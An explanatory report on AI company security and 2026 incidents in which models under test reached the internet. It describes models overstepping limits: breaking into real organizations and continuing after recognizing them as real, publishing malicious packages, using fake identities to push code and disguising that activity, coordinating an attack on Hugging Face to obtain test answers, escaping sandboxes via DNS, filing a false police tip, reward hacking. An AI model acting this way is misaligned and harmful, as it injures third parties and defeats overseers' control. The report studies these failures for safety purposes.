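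In August 2025, xAI claimed that its security was already sufficient to stop a motivated attacker without state backing from stealing critical information about its models. Anthropic's ASL-3 has a similar aim, but xAI gave far less detail about its controls than Anthropic did.

The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so those weights do not need protection from theft, but it still has unreleased models and unpublished training methods to protect. By the end of 2025, it did not appear to have published a security framework comparable to those of the American companies.

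### What outsiders have checked

| Subject | Promised or proposed | Reported to be in place | Checked by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research clusters, 2024 | Trusted computing for AI chips | Approved destinations only; several approvals for access to weights (OpenAI's claim) | A consultancy simulated attacks; OpenAI's account gives no results |
| OpenAI's 2025 changes | Not applicable | Tenting and some offline machines (unnamed sources) | No published check |
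| Anthropic's ASL-3 security | Lower limits on outgoing data | More than 100 controls (Anthropic's claim) | Certifications, and audits of an early design |
| Anthropic's 2026 roadmap | Major improvements by July 2027 | A prototype of a high-security environment (Anthropic's claim) | No published check |

Anthropic's certificates include SOC 2 Type 2, for which an auditor checks whether a company's chosen controls worked over several months, and ISO 27001, which covers how a company manages information security. Both show that an outsider has examined the evidence. But many ordinary software firms hold the same certificates, and confirming that a company follows its procedures doesn't show that those procedures would stop a skilled thief.

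The audits of the ASL-3 design were more relevant. Anthropic says they produced important suggestions for improvement, which implies that the first design had real weaknesses, but the company doesn't describe them. It also hires specialists to attack its systems and pays outsiders who report flaws. Its rule called for 5% to 10% of staff to work on security, and 5.2% did in May 2025, including people in "security-adjacent" jobs.

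Independent graders mostly work from documents. For its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, asked a panel of experts to grade eight companies using public information and answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or lower. These grades cover safety in general, and security is only one part. The panel also could not test the companies' networks, so a company that describes its controls well can score higher than one with better controls that says little about them.

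Oversight of Anthropic's risk reports has become somewhat stronger. According to Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of the reports since April 2026, and must approve the reviewers. A reviewer could ask for the evidence behind a claim, which an ordinary reader can't do.

This could be useful, because a company can be wrong about its own safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a filter against biological and chemical weapons requests had been missing from part of its systems for eleven months without its knowledge, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web reported the scale of the failure in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filter does not protect weights from theft, but a bandwidth limit or an approval rule could fail in the same way,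 leaving out one group of machines without anyone noticing until someone checked.

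## What do known breaches and leaks show about security in practice?

Most publicly known thefts and leaks in AI research began with an employee, a careless setting or a flaw in someone else's software. They exposed internal messages, design documents, source code and passwords, which companies usually keep on ordinary internet-connected machines. Weights have also leaked in two well-known cases, both times through people who were allowed to have them. No public case appears to involve a thief breaking into a leading AI company and copying a frontier model's weights, though such a theft may have gone undetected.

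### A link that stayed open for almost three years

In July 2020, AI researchers at Microsoft published a link on GitHub for downloading their image recognition models. The link contained an access token, a string of characters that works like a key. The token gave access to a whole storage account, which also held 38 terabytes of private data. The security firm Wiz discovered the exposure and reported in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages.

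The token was due to expire in October 2021, but the day after it expired, somebody extended it to 2051. Wiz found the link in June 2023 while scanning the internet for badly configured storage, and Microsoft disabled it two days later. The token also let visitors change or delete files, so an attacker could have hidden malicious code in the models, which Microsoft instructed other researchers to download and run.

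Microsoft (2023) said that the link had exposed no customer data and had put no other internal services at risk. It also admitted that its scanner had detected the link, but that the alert had been marked as a false alarm. Microsoft didn't say in its post whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link. This can be hard to establish afterwards because, according to Wiz, Microsoft's cloud logged the use of such tokens only if someone had turned on logging for that storage account.

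Programmers often leak passwords and keys. RAND cites an estimate that 5.5 of every 1,000 changes saved to GitHub contain a password, key or similar secret. The estimate covers software in general, but AI researchers routinely publish code, data and models, so they have many chances to make the same mistake.

### An engineer with legitimate access

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had access to confidential information through his job. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of it to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. During this period, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese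 company and began founding another.

In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. By then he had kept copies outside Google's control for about 19 months. The department doesn't say who discovered the theft. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors also alleged that he had an intern use his badge to make it look as though he was at the office.

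Limiting the speed of outgoing data would have done little here. Assuming 100 kilobytes per page, 2,000 pages would come to 200 megabytes, which takes about 27 minutes to send at one megabit per second. Restricting where data could be sent could have helped more, but Ding sent the files to Google's own cloud service, which Google's staff presumably need to use. The restriction would therefore have had to distinguish personal accounts from company ones.

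A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August, the judge threw out the espionage counts, finding insufficient evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. Google has said it cooperated with law enforcement.

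The theft convictions stood. In September the judge called Ding's conduct a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, and sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, and in October the State Department imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

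### Two intrusions at OpenAI

By April 2023, a hacker had entered an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and copied details about the design of the company's technology. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) relays a New York Times report based on anonymous sources, who said the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. The reports don't specify how long the intrusion lasted or who noticed it.

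OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board that April, but not the public. According to Fox Business' *Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*, they kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they didn't notify law enforcement. The public learned of the intrusion from the newspaper about 15 months later. OpenAI then told Jackson that it had identified and fixed the underlying problem. Many companies decide what to disclose by asking whether customers' data was involved, but this test doesn't cover research ideas, which can be among an AI company's most valuable secrets.

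In July 2026, researchers from the security startup Hacktron AI got into OpenAI through the public forum where people discuss its products. They were looking for flaws under OpenAI's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report them. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* describes how they combined a flaw in the forum's outdated software with a weakness in how it shared logins with other OpenAI services. This let them take over employees' accounts on ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and one account gave them access to OpenAI's private code.

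The researchers proposed a harmless change to the code as proof, then stopped and reported the flaws. They said they had not studied or downloaded the code. OpenAI reportedly fixed the problem within 14 hours and paid them $6,500. The company confirmed the findings, and the researchers published their account in September.

An employee's AI chat account can be a route to source code, because people connect AI assistants to other services so that the assistants can work there. Mediafax's *Război între AI-uri* lists the code-hosting service GitHub, the messaging service Slack and email among the possible connections. A thief who takes over the account may get access to everything its owner has connected, without stealing a separate password for each service.

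The researchers also used AI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had struggled to find a way in through the forum, but the newer Opus 5 turned the flaw into a working attack in about three hours, according to Hacktron. That time covers only one stage of the attack, and the researchers were specialists using a version of Claude with fewer restrictions on hacking. Even so, RAND's 2024 scale, which allows a professional hacker several weeks for a moderate-effort operation, may now overstate how long such work takes.

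### Malicious packages and vulnerable tools

In 2022, an attacker used PyPI to insert malicious code into the nightly, or prerelease, version of PyTorch by replacing torchtriton, a package that the Linux version depended on. RAND says the replacement extracted sensitive data from the computers it infected. The victims only had to install a well-known library from its usual source, as AI researchers do every day.

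A package mirror with a fixed set of older copies could have protected its users, but a mirror that fetches new packages on request could have passed on the malicious package. An allowlist might have stopped the stolen data from leaving, though attackers can sometimes hide small amounts of data in traffic that firewalls let through, such as lookups of website addresses.

Attackers can also exploit mistakes in legitimate software. Many leading AI companies use Ray, a framework that spreads AI work across many machines. RAND reports that several flaws in Ray allowed attackers to tamper with models, reach sensitive data and use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. Mining puts a heavy load on a machine, so its owner has a fair chance of noticing, but an attacker who only read files would be harder to detect.

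RAND considers AI software less secure than the software most engineers are used to, because developers work fast and depend on a lot of unaudited code. This makes software suppliers an attractive target, since one malicious package can reach many laboratories.

### Weights that left with permission

By 2024, RAND knew of one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked irreversibly. It cited a language model from Meta in March 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Meta had offered its model, LLaMA, to approved outside researchers before somebody posted it publicly. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the January leak and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

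Meta and Mistral had both deliberately let the weights leave their networks, so neither leak required anyone to break into either company. If the companies had limited outgoing data, they would have exempted these transfers.

### What would have stopped each case?

The answers in the table are judgments, made on the assumption that each organization had applied the measure to whatever it lost or exposed. Some depend on unpublished details.

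| Case | Air gap | Egress limit | Ordinary care with passwords and permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's open link | Yes, for the private files | Not for the passwords, which are tiny | Yes |
| OpenAI's public forum, 2026 | Yes, for the source code | No | Probably, with better separation of logins |
| Flaws in Ray | Yes, against remote attackers | Partly; it could block contact with mining networks | Perhaps, by limiting who could reach the software |
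| PyTorch's nightly version | It would have kept the data in, but not necessarily the package out | Probably, with a strict allowlist | No |
| OpenAI's internal forum, 2023 | Yes, against a remote hacker | No; forum posts are small | Unknown |
| Linwei Ding | Partly; he could have photographed documents | Only with a rule that recognized personal accounts | Partly, with narrower access |
| Meta's and Mistral's leaked models | No | No | No; the recipients had permission |

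An air gap looks best in the table partly because the table leaves out the expense and the disruption to work. OpenAI could have put its internal forum on an isolated network, but then employees couldn't have read it on their ordinary laptops. Isolating the source code would have cut researchers off from most of the tools they use to write it. Ordinary care would have prevented fewer cases, but it is much cheaper and barely interferes with research. Microsoft could have avoided its exposure by putting the public models in a separate storage account, as Wiz recommends.

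Egress limits would have done little in most of these cases because the exposed material was small or the organization had meant to share something. None of these cases shows how well such limits would protect frontier weights, which are far larger.

### RAND's catalogue of attacks

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups. RAND included a method if there was evidence that somebody had used it successfully on a real digital system, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts reported real uses that were not public. Most of the examples come from outside AI, so the list shows what attackers can do but not what they have done to AI companies.

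| Group (number of methods) | Typical method | Closest public case in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code (4) | Exploiting a flaw in software | OpenAI's public forum, 2026 |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Tricking an employee; finding an exposed key | Microsoft's open link |
| Undermining the access control system (4) | Breaking encryption or a login system | OpenAI's shared logins, 2026 |
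| Bypassing the main security system (3) | Finding a misconfiguration or a forgotten copy | Microsoft's backups |
| AI-specific attacks (5) | Tampering with AI software; reconstructing a model from its answers | PyTorch's nightly version |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Crossing an air gap; reading electromagnetic emissions; wiretapping | None found |
| Unauthorized physical access (7) | Anything from borrowing a device to a military takeover | None found |
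| Supply chain attacks (3) | Compromising a supplier's code, equipment or staff | PyTorch's nightly version |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribery, extortion or placing a recruit in a job | Ding, though the court record doesn't show that anyone bribed or planted him |

The AI-specific group includes one attack that a company can't block at the network without blocking customers too. Researchers sent ordinary queries to several OpenAI models and, by analyzing the answers, recovered part of each, the table of numbers that represents words. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought recovering a whole model this way would be very easy, while others thought it obviously infeasible.

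The two empty rows cover kinds of attack that thieves and governments have used elsewhere. RAND cites a survey of 17 malware families that used USB drives to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years, all 17 suspected to be the work of states. One expert told RAND that automated tests on secret and top secret networks found about 300 unintended communications a year. On physical attacks, RAND describes robbers who incapacitated a guard at a Chicago data center and took server equipment, and soldiers who broke into data centers across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup.

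An empty row may mean that no one has tried these methods on an AI company, perhaps because easier ones were enough. RAND notes that Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers, got sensitive information from Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, partly by deceiving employees. A state that can do the same has little reason to send soldiers or tap a cable. If AI companies get better at ordinary security, attackers who have the resources for more exotic methods will have more reason to use them.

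### Why successful espionage stays hidden

A company still has its files after a thief copies them, so it may never notice the theft. If it does notice, it has reasons to stay silent, including embarrassment and the risk that the details would help other attackers. The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI became public only because people spoke to a newspaper.

The other cases also came to light for reasons unrelated to how serious they were. Wiz looks for exposed data and publishes what it finds, which helps it sell security products. Hacktron's researchers had permission to look for flaws and wanted credit for finding them. Ding's case went to court, where prosecutors had to present their evidence. Disclosure in these ways is more likely for mistakes that a friendly outsider can find and crimes by people whom American police can arrest. A foreign intelligence officer who stole the same files from abroad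 would be much less likely to face a trial.

A thief who posts a model online or demands a ransom reveals the theft, while a state that wants to study the model or run it privately gains nothing by telling anyone. The lack of public cases is therefore better evidence that criminal gangs haven't stolen frontier weights than that spies haven't.

Suppose, for illustration, that states had stolen frontier weights ten times, and that each theft independently had a 5% chance of becoming public by now. The chance that all ten would still be secret is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so a lack of public reports would be only weak evidence that the ten thefts had not happened. If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, the chance that all ten would still be secret would be about 0.1%, and a lack of reports would be strong evidence.

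Nobody knows how likely a theft of model weights is to become public, but RAND gives reasons to think the probability is low. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most campaigns by skilled, persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them. An earlier RAND study found that software flaws known only to the people exploiting them typically stayed secret for five years. A skilled theft of weights in 2024 could therefore easily still be secret in late 2026.

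## What happened in 2026 when models under test reached the internet?

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI acted on computers that were not part of their tests. In the worst cases, they broke into real organizations and took passwords or data. No human attacker directed these intrusions. The models were trying to finish tasks that researchers had set. Many of them already had internet access, either by mistake or because the testers wanted it on, so they did not have to escape from anything. The main exception was OpenAI's agents, which got past a barrier in July and attacked Hugging Face.

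Many of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a tester invents a scenario, hides a piece of text called the flag on another machine, and asks the model to break in and find it. The model is following its instructions as long as the computers it attacks belong to the exercise.

### Internet left on by mistake

Anthropic began looking for similar cases on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the real systems of three organizations. All six runs used test environments from Irregular, an outside testing firm. The machines were online, although Anthropic's prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access. The two companies had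 misunderstood each other about the set-up, and neither had noticed the internet connection.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. Irregular had given a fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, found the real company and attacked it. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a September follow-up, Anthropic added that the model had deleted records. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack.

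Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI. It put a lot of effort into getting the account it needed, at one point looking for money to pay for a phone number. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malware. Claude had not picked this company as a target, but it used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

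An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets when it couldn't reach the one it was assigned, then broke into one company's web application. It stopped after identifying the system as real.

Anthropic's July search also missed a set of runs that had been online, which the company found in August while collecting transcripts for METR to review. In one of those runs, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

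OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website from Irregular's environment, where a fictional target's name again matched a real address. One model exploited a basic flaw, then found and used credentials for operating the site. OpenAI wrote that Irregular had told it about related incidents involving other laboratories in the same environment. According to the Greek technology publication Infocom, Meta confirmed in August that its model Muse Spark had broken into another company's systems because of a similar testing mistake.

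### Internet on by design

Some testers gave models internet access on purpose. On July 25, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began a hacking evaluation that covered seven models and 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do. The agents had permission to attack only a set of simulated networks.

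In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond those networks, and UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change.

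The agent also tried to get real people, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code by sending those people messages and files. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful.

The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took the other two unsanctioned actions, used an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. It also opened accounts with outside providers and put a server containing attack code on the public internet. OpenAI said the server hadn't worked as intended and that there was no evidence that any real system had contacted it.

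Anthropic's internal tests also involved live websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which the company published on October 9, 2026, describes a series of milder cases, some on websites run by American federal, state and local agencies. The case that attracted the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, which was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages.

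On July 18, Haiku submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, writing as if it were a witness that it remembered someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* points out that the page did not describe a suspect. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Haiku's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators.

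In another test, Anthropic told Haiku to stop before the final submission of a form. The model submitted it several times anyway, apparently because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model had a practice copy of a government form, but submitted the real form when the copy failed to load or when it closed the copy by accident. After a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and used it to run commands there until it had finished its calculations.

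Mythos 5 twice got around restrictions on public data that normally cost money. One of these cases happened while an Anthropic researcher was using the model for work, not during a test. Several models also used link-shortening services to evade a limit in their web tools.

Anthropic said all of these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins. That seems a fair description of the results, but the safeguard that worked in Philadelphia was the police's.

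### Isolation intended but incomplete

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents that attacked Hugging Face off the internet, but they got out, mainly through its package mirror. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an "even more capable" one. According to Infocom, the agents were working on ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks.

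Hugging Face counted tens of thousands of automated actions. METR reviewed the incident and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents intended to steal the answers to their test. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the scoring program worked, but on either account they were trying to do well on the test.

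Most accounts, including METR's, describe the incident as an evaluation, but one critic in OODA Loop's *What Happened* says that the models were in training at the time, shared advice on hacking and cheating, and "were trained on that basis." If so, the incident could have strengthened the behavior that caused it, because training reinforces whatever earns a reward.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology later sued OpenAI over the incident. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit.

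Moonshot's model Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment based on UK AISI's framework and copied answers from GitHub, Infocom reports. On September 20, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on outgoing connections and sent a query to an outside chatbot, according to an OpenAI account reported by the news agency Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run. The query was trivial compared with the Hugging Face attack two months earlier, but it happened after OpenAI had tightened its controls.

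Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company also checked its own sandboxes and found no recent internal evaluation in which a model had broken out to reach forbidden outside resources. The company did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to a break-in elsewhere.

### How long the incidents went unnoticed

The delays in the table come from the published dates. Where a company gave only a month, the table shows the possible range.

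| Case | Event | Discovery | Notification | Event to discovery | Discovery to notification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 at Irregular | January | August | By September 9 | 6 to 8 months | Under 6 weeks |
| Earliest of Anthropic's other cases at Irregular | April | July 24 | July 27 | 85 to 114 days | 3 days |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 20, by OpenAI | Hugging Face already knew | 9 days from the start | Not applicable |
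| Philadelphia police form | July 18 | September 28 | October 7 | 72 days | 9 days |
| UK AISI's hacking exercise | July 25 to 28 | July 28 | August 3, to OpenAI | 3 days from the start | 6 days |
| OpenAI's models at Irregular | Not published | By July 29 | By August 4 | Unknown | Under a week after OpenAI learned of it |
| OpenAI's training run | September 20 | By September 25 | Not published | 5 days at most | Unknown |

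UK AISI responded quickly because its security staff monitored the data leaving its systems. An unusual transfer set off an alert on the morning of July 28, and the institute ended every run within an hour. But this was general security monitoring, and the institute had not been monitoring the agents' behavior during the test.

Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first two organizations it reached had not noticed the intrusions. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a live monitor could have had hours to intervene.

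Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible. An attack by hundreds of agents is much easier to notice than a single false form.

Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip 19 days after publishing the results of its scan of 481 million transcripts. It had scanned for incidents comparable to the break-ins, so it could easily have missed a web form submission. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, the police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable. The full delay was 81 days.

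The table includes only incidents that somebody eventually found. Cases that nobody has noticed yet would make the typical delay longer.

### Competing explanations

In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test set-up for its three incidents, which it considered closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a failure of the model to act as its developers intend). The company had given Claude false information about the internet and had not said which systems were off limits, so Claude could have mistaken a real company for part of the test.

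By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It had rerun the models from various points in the original transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual outputs without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to recognize a real system.

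Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue and had pursued its task recklessly. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were.

The most reassuring part of the July account was that the research model stopped when it realized its target was real. In most reruns, however, it kept attacking. Opus 4.7 went ahead significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

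UK AISI's researchers reached similar conclusions about their own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often attacked people even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people were simulated. Models from other companies had the same problem, but it was especially pronounced in Mythos 5.

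Newer models were less willing to take harmful actions in Anthropic's simulations. In a replica of the capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently online. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from models recognizing that they were being tested.

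Another explanation is that models learn to get around obstacles through reward hacking, or cheating for a high score, during training. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as loopholes and broken tasks. It later trained a model on 80 environments with known loopholes as an experiment. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems to a greater degree than before this training.

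The experiment shows that flawed training can produce this kind of behavior, but not that it caused the incidents. Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found no single root cause. The behavior didn't become more common during training runs, though it probably would have if the environments had directly rewarded it. After the milder cases on live websites, Anthropic still decided to fix or remove environments that reward models for working around tool restrictions, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

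Obstacles to completing the task seem to have contributed to several incidents. Opus 4.7 and the research model turned to outside systems after having trouble reaching their targets. UK AISI misconfigured some of its prompts, so agents treated the exercise as impossible to solve within the rules. But in some runs, agents broke the rules even though they had what they needed to solve the exercise properly.

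The missing filters mattered too. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked all three incidents it first disclosed. Filters against hacking would probably have done little to prevent the false police tip, which required no hacking.

Better monitoring would have shortened many of these incidents. When Anthropic tested new monitors on the old transcripts, those designed to block actions in real time reliably caught the behavior. But another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on that reasoning.

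Poor configuration explains how models reached strangers' computers through Irregular's environment. It can't fully explain why some of them kept attacking despite signs that the systems were real, and it doesn't explain UK AISI's open connection, which was deliberate. Better-behaved models would still need isolation. UK AISI says in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

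### How often models went out of bounds

Only two of the disclosures give enough information to calculate a rate per run.

| Set of runs | Runs | Runs with unauthorized actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July review | 141,006 | 6 | 0.004% |
| UK AISI, all models | 122 | 10 | 8% |
| UK AISI, Mythos 5 only | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| UK AISI, GPT-5.6 Sol only | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| UK AISI, the other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

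Anthropic's rate of about one run in 23,500 almost certainly understates the danger of an open connection, because it counts every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and most of the company's hacking tests were not connected. The rate among runs that were online is unknown and probably much higher. UK AISI's runs were all online, but they were few, they involved an unusually difficult exercise, and some agents reused what others had left behind. The 21% figure for Mythos 5 is therefore also not a good estimate for other tests.

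Companies run so many tests that even a low rate can produce many incidents. At one in 23,500, a million runs would include about 43 with unauthorized actions. The harm from each incident also varies widely. Four runs of Opus 4.7 affected one company, while a single run of Mythos 5 put malicious code on 15 systems.

Agents that share information can misbehave together. About 700 agents joined the attack at Hugging Face. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1 in 23,500 chance of joining, the expected number of attackers would have been about 0.05.

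## What have AI companies disconnected since July 2026?

OpenAI has cut off live internet access for frontier models in training and in most evaluations, and Anthropic has done the same for its internal evaluations. Both companies kept their researchers' computers and their products online. OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training twice, for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days starting September 20. Its training systems still have a few outside connections. Most public information about the new barriers comes from the companies that built them.

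### OpenAI's two pauses

Before July, when a model needed certain software packages, OpenAI gave the model's sandbox access to Artifactory, the commercial program the company used as its package mirror.

After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI wrote on August 18 that it had restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, but that some workloads had to change before they could resume.

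On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. "Critical" is the highest level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for managing severe risks. Astra had no part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios thought OpenAI could be the first frontier laboratory to commit to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns.

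As part of the slowdown, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while researchers used smaller runs to study the models' behavior and check the safeguards. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI's August 18 post also set out stricter isolation rules. Programs that run code written by a model now need a stronger sandbox, and so does software that a model's output could compromise. For example, a malicious file from a model could exploit a flaw in the scoring program that opens it. In July, flaws in one shared service had been enough to open a path to the internet. OpenAI designed its network controls so that a break-in at one workload or supporting service would not by itself open such a path.

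A second barrier helps most when the two fail for different reasons. If each had an independent 1% chance of failing against a particular attack, both would fail once in 10,000 attacks. If both depended on the same password or configuration file, a single mistake could open both, and the second barrier would add little.

OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time instead of requesting when needed. It reserved the strictest rules for Astra, for models specialized in hacking, and for other cyber-related work.

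On September 20, a model in training still reached a public chatbot by sending it questions through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numeric addresses. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the company blocked the route at two independent layers and limited DNS lookups to approved domains and record types. It also said it would not resume training that model.

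During this pause, on September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The long-term goal is a safety case, a detailed argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI would be difficult.

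OpenAI resumed frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on October 1. On October 23, it announced that it was training frontier models without live internet access. The change was older than the announcement, although Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, described the company as having "begun" to cut off access. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, OpenAI said the model had found a way outside its offline environment in September, so the company must have been using that environment by then.

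### Anthropic's restrictions on evaluations

Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations in July. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. On August 31, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company described moving its cyber evaluations to verified offline sandboxes.

The verification matters because Claude had broken into real organizations from machines that its instructions described as offline. A tester can start by trying to open an outside website from inside the sandbox, which should fail. This test would catch an ordinary connection left on by mistake. It could miss an indirect route, such as a package mirror or the DNS lookups that OpenAI's model used, so a thorough check has to cover every service the sandbox can contact.

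On October 9, Anthropic extended the restrictions to its internal evaluations generally, after finding that Claude had misused live websites in tests unrelated to hacking. The Tribune reports that the company discontinued some public evaluations and moved others offline. Search Engine Journal says simply that Anthropic cut live web access for internal evaluations.

Moving a public benchmark offline can make its scores harder to compare. If Anthropic tests a model on stored pages and a competitor uses the live web, the two models may find different information even if they are equally good at searching. A developer could avoid this by sharing the stored pages, though copyright might make that difficult.

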